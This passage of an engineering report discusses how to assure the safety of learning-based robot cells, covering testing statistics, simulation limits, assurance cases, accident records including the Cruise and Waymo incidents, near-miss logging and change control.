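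Two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together because they use up the same safety margin. Suppose a robot cell has 0.30 m of spare distance. An extra delay of 100 ms uses 0.26 m, and a 7 cm camera shift uses 0.07 m. Either fault alone fits within the margin, but together they need 0.33 m.

In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) tested a learned policy on a simulated arm. They turned the fixed camera around the workspace and delayed the policy's computations, with 200 runs for each combination of camera angle and delay. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm or pressed on something other than its target with more than 150 N.

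| Camera position | Unsafe runs, no added delay | Unsafe runs, 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The last figure is 33.5 percentage points higher than the 25% of runs that would be unsafe if the two effects simply added up. Even with a delay of 200 ms, about as long as the policy takes to run on an ordinary graphics card, the combined effect was 16.5 percentage points larger than the sum.

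The combined effect was clearly larger than the sum of the separate effects in only six of the twelve combinations tested, and a knocked bracket would rarely turn a camera by 60°. But the results are still a strong reason to test the computer and the camera position together. Ten faults form 45 pairs, so the builder can start with pairs that reduce the same margin, such as a delay and a distance error.

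### What simulation can establish

A simulator can run thousands of dangerous tests without hurting anyone, and it does not have to be realistic to be useful. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) cites evidence that even crude simulations can reveal bugs in robot navigation. For example, if a simulated arm drives through a worker because the software treats missing data as empty space, that is a real bug even if the simulation is crude.

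A simulation without accidents is weak evidence that the real robot is safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a safety claim may fail on hardware because sensor noise, contact forces or motor limits differ from those in the simulation. A policy can do its task equally well on the real robot even when the safety assumption behind it no longer holds.

The builder can partly correct for these differences by repeating some simulated trials on the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate average performance as

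estimate = average of the extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 80% of 40 real trials and 90% of the matching simulated ones. If it succeeds in 88% of 1,000 further simulations, subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 78%. In experiments, this method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%, but it gave no reduction when the simulator was too unlike the real robot.

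This works for common outcomes such as task success. But if an injury occurs once in a million handovers, the 40 real trials will almost certainly contain none, so they can't show whether the simulator underestimates how often injuries happen.

### The statistical limit of testing

Suppose the cell runs for *N* hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of this result is e^(−*λN*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

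e^(−*λN*) = 0.05, so *λ* = 2.996/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test would have at most a 5% chance of finishing without failures.

| Time without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 40 hours, one working week | One failure in 13 hours |
| 8,760 hours, one year of continuous running | One in 2,900 hours |
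| 3 million hours, about 340 years | One in 1 million hours |

PL d and SIL 2 require a rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so a successful week of trials is far too short to show that a cell meets them. Similarly, Ma and colleagues' 100 noisy runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in up to 3% of such runs.

A thousand identical cells could accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days, but people would have to work beside them before anyone had shown that the cells were safe. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the hours count only for the version of the software that ran, so the count may have to start again after an update.

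Testing only the critical moments is faster. If a worker reaches in 60 times an hour, 3 million hours contain 180 million reaches. A machine that presents a dummy hand every two seconds would still need more than 11 years to simulate them all. Showing the camera the same glove 180 million times would also prove little about other gloves, because the tests would not be independent.

### Why design evidence has to carry part of the case

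Testing alone cannot show such a low rate, so the builder also has to use knowledge of how the system works. The scanner's maker can calculate failure rates from component data and show that self-tests detect most faults. An engineer can verify that no command from the policy can cancel the scanner's stop, which makes the policy's error rate matter much less. In Bajrami and colleagues' cells, a learned camera system only recommended changes to the scanner's field, so its errors could not weaken the existing protection.

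Bayesian statistics can combine evidence about a robot's design with test results. Suppose the dangerous failure rate is either negligible or one in 10,000 hours. At the higher rate, the robot would have only a 5% chance of running for 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure. After such a run, an assessor who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of 4.7%. An assessor who initially gave it a probability of 10%, because of good design evidence, should now give it 0.6%.

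Real failure rates have more than two possible values, and assessors rarely know how likely each is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a cautious alternative in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief.

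Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, applied this approach to tests that may not be independent. They found that if an assessor's confidence in the system is below a certain level before testing starts, even a long run of good results eventually reduces that confidence. This is because tests that never produce a failure may just be repeating the same easy situation.

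### Does 99% detection satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues claim that PRISM, their monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely, can meet SIL 2 because it recognises over 99% of the states in which the robot cannot. That percentage resembles a SIL 2 limit from the separate scale that IEC 61508 uses for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year. On that scale, a SIL 2 function must fail in fewer than one in 100 cases.

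PRISM's monitor would have to act far more often, because the danger peaked whenever the robot picked up or put down an object. The hourly limit therefore applies instead. If the monitor had to recognise one dangerous situation an hour and missed 0.62% of them, it would fail about once every 160 hours, roughly 6,200 times as often as the limit allows.

The 0.62% is based on individual simulated states, many of them moments apart in the same run, so it is not a failure rate per situation either. The monitor might miss one state and catch the next, or miss a whole series. At that threshold, it also accepted only 62% of stoppable states. At other settings, it missed more unstoppable states, especially on a floor with more grip.

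Sun and colleagues refer to the reliability of both detection and intervention, but they measured only detection. A SIL covers the development process and everything from the sensors to the motors. PRISM's results support using it as an additional warning, but they don't establish any SIL.

### Searching for unknown hazardous situations

Even perfect results on the builder's list of conditions don't show that the system is safe in conditions missing from the list. ISO 21448, a standard for cars, deals with this problem. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard covers dangers from incomplete requirements or technical limits, and that these dangers appear only under a "triggering condition". In the example cell, the network's difficulty with kneeling people is a technical limit, and a dropped part that makes the worker kneel is a triggering condition.

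The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones so that they can deal with those too. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they must also show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

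The remaining risk is hard to judge. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate this risk but no method for determining how many hazardous situations exist or how likely they are. The problem grows as robots take on a wider range of tasks. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), Sinha, Dixit and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule for a household robot, such as not leaving a blanket on a heater.

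A robot cell that does only one task is easier to test. The builder can ask workers what they do when a part jams, vary the simulated scenes at random, and record every unexpected interruption in the supervised trials. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate then gives a rough chance that the next interruption will be of a new kind. If the trials produced 200 interruptions, and five were each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 5/200, or 2.5%. The estimate holds only while the work stays the same, and a new kind of interruption is not necessarily dangerous.

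### An assurance case for the example cell

An assurance case brings the evidence together in a structured argument, and is also called a safety case when its main claim is about safety. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes how engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with direct evidence. Hodge and colleagues recommend deriving separate safety requirements for each learned component from how it could contribute to an accident, and having independent testers check whether the component meets them on data not used for training.

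For the example cell, the main claim could be that the arm's risk to trained adults is acceptably low when it hands over 1 kg parts indoors. This version assumes the builder has added a light curtain above the bench.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before someone walking can reach it | The scanner works independently of the policy, and its field covers the longest delay | Scanner certificate, PL calculation, measured stops and dummy-leg tests | Someone could run, or climb onto the bench |
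| The arm stops if someone leans in over the bench | The light curtain detects anyone who reaches through it | Certificate and tests with a dummy arm at several heights | Someone could reach around the end |
| Contact during a handover stays within the limits | The safety controller limits speed and force | Force and pressure measurements with the real gripper and part | Someone could enter the wrong payload |
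| No policy error can override these protections | The policy cannot change the limits or cancel a stop | Wiring and software review, injected commands and combined faults | Both computers could share an undiscovered fault |
| The builder has found the important hazards | Several search methods now reveal few new situations | Worker interviews, simulations and trial records | Rare situations may not have occurred yet |

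The last column shows where the builder needs to do more work. Approval should be delayed because someone might climb onto the bench, and the arm could restart while they are within reach. A manual reset after every entry into the cell would prevent that restart. A sloping cover would make the bench hard to stand on, but the builder would then have to repeat the tests of the light curtain and the clamping points around it.

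## Learning from accidents and keeping the system safe in use

An assurance case describes the cell as it was when it was approved. Once people work there daily, the owner can check that description against the cell's records and against accidents elsewhere.

### What the accident statistics cover

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts deaths found by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot" and "laser guided". *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses OSHA's severe-injury reports. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also includes minor injuries. Figures for South Korea come from *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

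| Source | Place and period | Cases | Kind of robot | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | 24 during maintenance |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with severe injuries | 54 stationary, 23 mobile | Mainly finger amputations and fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unknown | 623 from contact with objects or equipment |
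| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Industrial robots | 355 in manufacturing |

Many of the deaths involved maintenance. The records describe the maintenance work in 17 cases, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Robot cells with many cameras and scanners need more of this work. The share of deaths that involved maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but Layne warns that the descriptions also became more detailed, so maintenance may have been just as common a factor earlier.

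The injuries also differed by type of robot. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for collision avoidance that detects individual limbs. A scanner near the floor is much better suited to protecting legs and feet from a mobile robot than fingers in a gripper.

Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the Ohio claims as "collaborative", but this doesn't mean that cobots caused three quarters of the injuries. The researchers based this classification on descriptions of one to three sentences, and the category includes tasks such as welding and material handling. In 202 claims the robot had no power, and 222 came from overexertion or similar strain, such as lifting parts.

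None of these counts gives the risk per hour of working beside a robot, because nobody knows how many hours people spent there. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped. That is plausible, but they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate a rate. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers went with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Robots may well take over dangerous jobs, which would reduce total injuries even if working beside a robot is risky.

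The accident statistics can't show whether a learned policy is safer or more dangerous than a fixed program. Most of the fatal cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded what kind of software controlled the robot. The figures do show where people are when a robot moves unexpectedly, which is relevant to learned policies because people will enter the cell to clear a jammed part whatever software runs the arm. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* calls for a standard classification of robot injuries, which would make later counts more useful.

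### Two workers inside the safeguards

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell in the United States to adjust a sensor. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker then told the operator to restart the equipment to test the repair. Three robots completed two cycles. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on the worker's head.

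The account mentions no sensor that detected the worker. The operator decided to restart at the victim's request, and the robot followed its program.

In February 2019, another worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door from inside. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which draws on an OSHA document. An interlock detects whether a door is closed, and the control system presumably treated the closed door as a sign that the machine was empty.

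Both accidents could happen in a cell with a learned policy, and a better policy would probably not prevent them.

### Humanoids at shows and demonstrations

In July 2026, makers of humanoid robots told Mint that they knew of no one their robots had seriously hurt or killed. Most known incidents are minor, and the evidence for them is mostly short videos.

The most instructive accident happened in February 2026. Futurism reported that a Unitree G1 kicked a man in the nose as he tried to stop it from tipping over. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for another robot maker, said the robot had learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". If Chen is right, the robot sensed that it was falling, its control policy produced leg movements to get it upright, and one of them hit the man. Training that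 rewards only standing up doesn't teach a robot to avoid hitting people. This is one person's explanation, and nobody has published the robot's data. Even so, the accident is a good reason to train staff not to catch a falling humanoid, which most people would do instinctively.

In Xi'an in April, a humanoid grabbed a student during a dance performance. Nobody was hurt. The supplier blamed possible radio interference from drones, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*. The researcher Gao Huan thought it more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after it began behaving abnormally. The same question applies to a dancing robot that struck a child in the face in a Shaanxi shopping mall and carried on with its routine. This account comes from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance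 Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). In June, another humanoid kicked a boy in Xinjiang while performing near children without clear barriers. The AI Incident Database lists the cause as not established, but a barrier would have protected the boy whatever the cause.

### The Cruise collision

The record is far more detailed for a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian. A human-driven car had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

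| Time | Sensed | Decided | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | A pedestrian and another car on paths that could meet | The software did not consider a collision between them | The car kept accelerating |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian entering its lane 6.6 m ahead, with only intermittent tracking | No braking yet | The car sped up slightly |
| −0.25 s | Something occupying the lane | Brake and steer | The car hit her at 30 km/h |
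| 0 s | A collision, wrongly classified as a side impact | Pull over instead of staying put | The car ran over her and stopped after 1.78 s |
| 1.83 s | Her legs in a side camera's image, which the software did not track | Continue to the kerb | The car dragged her 6 m at up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 s | A slipping wheel | Stop because of impaired movement | The car came to rest at 8.8 s |

The investigators found that the car would have avoided the collision if it had braked 0.78 s before impact. Instead, it took another 0.53 s to send the brake command, and in that time it covered about 4.4 of the remaining 6.6 m. They found no hardware or software failure, yet the car lost track of a person who had just been hit a few feet away.

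The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. It had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for a remote assistant to intervene, and was already moving again when one connected. The manoeuvre was also unnecessary. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb but had misjudged its position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

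Koopman concludes that after a collision, a vehicle should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. The same rule suits mobile robots and humanoids. A fixed arm may still back off by a centimetre to free a trapped hand, but it should not resume its task or move to a parking position.

Cruise's response made matters worse. Its contracted remote assistants could see and hear what had happened almost at once, but the company first labelled the event a minor collision. Its crisis team did not have clear confirmation of the dragging for more than six hours. Staff abandoned the written procedure for such events as "too manually intensive". Cruise also kept its other cars on the road. Three weeks later, California suspended its permits, which the regulator said was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Koopman advises readers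 to assume that the investigation reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so the actual response may have been even less orderly.

### Waymo's construction closures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a much better record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...". But its cars kept driving into closed construction zones.

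Six Waymo robotaxis entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven did so near San Francisco in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled almost 3,900 cars in June. The recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, gives two possible causes, of which better detection would fix only the first: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

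Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. In November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, noting that the incidents followed Waymo's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then filed two more recalls and was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The incidents at the closures caused no collisions or injuries.

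The average injury rate can be low despite all this. If one mile in 10,000 runs past a closure, and the risk of injury there is ten times higher than elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 0.09%. Nobody would spot that increase in the statistics, even though construction workers would notice the danger at the closures.

By November, Waymo had known about the problem for seven months. But closures differ in their cones, signs and lane layouts, so a fix that works on the recorded ones can fail on the next. Waymo had a similar experience with stopped school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that officials in Austin counted at least five illegal passes after a software update meant to prevent them. If a robot has made an error in one encounter out of 100, its owner needs about 300 varied encounters in a row without an error to be 95% confident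 that the error rate is now below 1%.

### Recording stops and near misses

The Cruise investigators could see the woman's legs in a camera image, although the car's software had failed to track them. If a robot stores only its network's outputs, nobody can find out later whether the camera failed to capture a person or the network failed to detect them. The owner of the example cell should therefore keep the raw sensor data from before and after every stop.

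The computer can hold the last 30 seconds of depth-camera images in memory and save them, together with the next 30 seconds, each time the arm stops. A camera that takes 30 images a second, with 640 × 480 points and five bytes per point, produces 46 MB a second, so ten stops need 28 GB, while recording a whole eight-hour shift would need 1.3 TB. The images after the stop matter because the first videos that Cruise's remote staff received did not include the dragging of the pedestrian. The file should also contain the scanner's distances, the joint angles, the policy's commands, the safety controller's signals and the version of every program, all timed by the same clock. The recorder needs a small battery to survive a power cut. Since the images show people at work, the owner should limit who may view them and how long the company keeps them.

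Severe accidents are too rare for one factory to learn much from its own. Near misses are more frequent, and in this cell they would include:

- a stop that left less distance than the builder had calculated;
- any contact, even a harmless one;
- a person inside the danger zone while the arm was able to move;
- a movement towards a person that the safety controller had to block.

The computer can record the first and last of these if the cell measures people's positions, but the owner depends on workers to report many of the others. They will report little if doing so gets them into trouble. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI alleges that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a skull. The summary mentions no court finding that supports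 his claim, but staff who believe such stories will report fewer near misses.

A rise in reports can mean more danger or more willingness to report, just as better descriptions may explain the rise in recorded maintenance deaths. The automatic records are easier to compare from month to month. They can show, for example, that the arm now stops with 25 cm to spare instead of 40 cm, even if nobody has complained.

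### False alarms and bypassed safeguards

A false alarm interrupts production, and it also endangers anyone who has to enter the cell to clear it. Robots have killed people during jobs such as sensor cleaning and troubleshooting. If a camera cover needs wiping five times a shift, someone has to enter the danger zone more than 1,000 times a year, assuming one shift a day and 220 working days. Moving the camera away from the dust would prevent most of those visits.

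A workable rule is that after the third similar false alarm in a shift, an engineer uses the recordings to find the cause before anyone changes a setting.

People bypass safeguards for ordinary reasons. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts how Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a safety fence in 1981 instead of opening it, which would have cut the robot's power. The robot's arm crushed him, and his colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In 1984, an American worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of a robot crushed him to death. He had taken a one-week course in robotics three weeks earlier.

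Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and lockout for any non-routine work. Each person who enters puts their own padlock on the power switch, so no colleague can restart the robot while they are inside. This would have protected the worker who closed the door from within. The worker who wanted to watch the repaired robot run needed the power on. Somebody will eventually defeat a safeguard that makes a job impossible, so the owner also has to provide a safe way to watch, such as a window or a camera image outside the cell.

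Training has to reach temporary staff as well. In Ohio, 114 of the 1,076 claims came from temporary help agency workers, 98 of whom were working in manufacturing. Everyone who works near the cell should know how to stop the arm.

### Controlling changes

The evidence in an assurance case applies to one combination of policy, tool, layout and surroundings. The owner should name a person who must approve every change to these, and decide in advance which acceptance tests each kind of change invalidates.

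| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat before people return |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Expected movements, monitor thresholds | Injected commands, recalibration of the monitor, supervised trials |
| New gripper or part | Stopping distance, contact pressure, payload setting | Stopping and force measurements |
| Moved bench, bin or camera | Scanner field, hidden areas, places where the arm can trap a hand | Field and calibration tests, force measurements at new trapping points |
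| New lamps, windows or work clothes | Detection by cameras and networks | Detection tests in the new conditions |
| New safety settings or software | Every stop that uses them | All tests of those stops |

Model updates need the most care because a new version can improve the average while getting worse in one situation. The owner can introduce one in stages:

1. Run the new version on the saved recordings of stops and near misses, and compare its commands with the old version's.
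2. Let it run alongside the old one in the working cell, with its commands recorded but not carried out.
3. Let it control the arm at low speed with nobody in reach, then repeat the tests from the table.
4. Use it in one cell for a few weeks before installing it in others, and keep the old version ready.

The replay in the first step tests the new policy's first reaction well but its later behavior poorly, because the recorded images depend on what the old policy did. After a second or two, the new policy would have moved the arm somewhere else and seen a different scene.

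A robot system can change without anyone approving it. Brakes wear, a forklift knocks a bracket, and a supplier's computer may update itself overnight. The owner should block automatic updates, set the safety controller not to start with an unapproved software version, and measure the robot's stopping distance at fixed intervals.

After a dangerous failure, staff should first help anyone who is hurt. Nobody should then restart the robot or change its settings until someone has saved the recordings and noted the software versions and the position of everything in the cell. Other cells with the same policy probably have the same weakness, so the owner should restrict them too. The restriction can be partial. Waymo took its cars off the freeways but kept them running on city streets. A factory could suspend handovers in every affected cell while the arms keep picking parts with nobody in reach.
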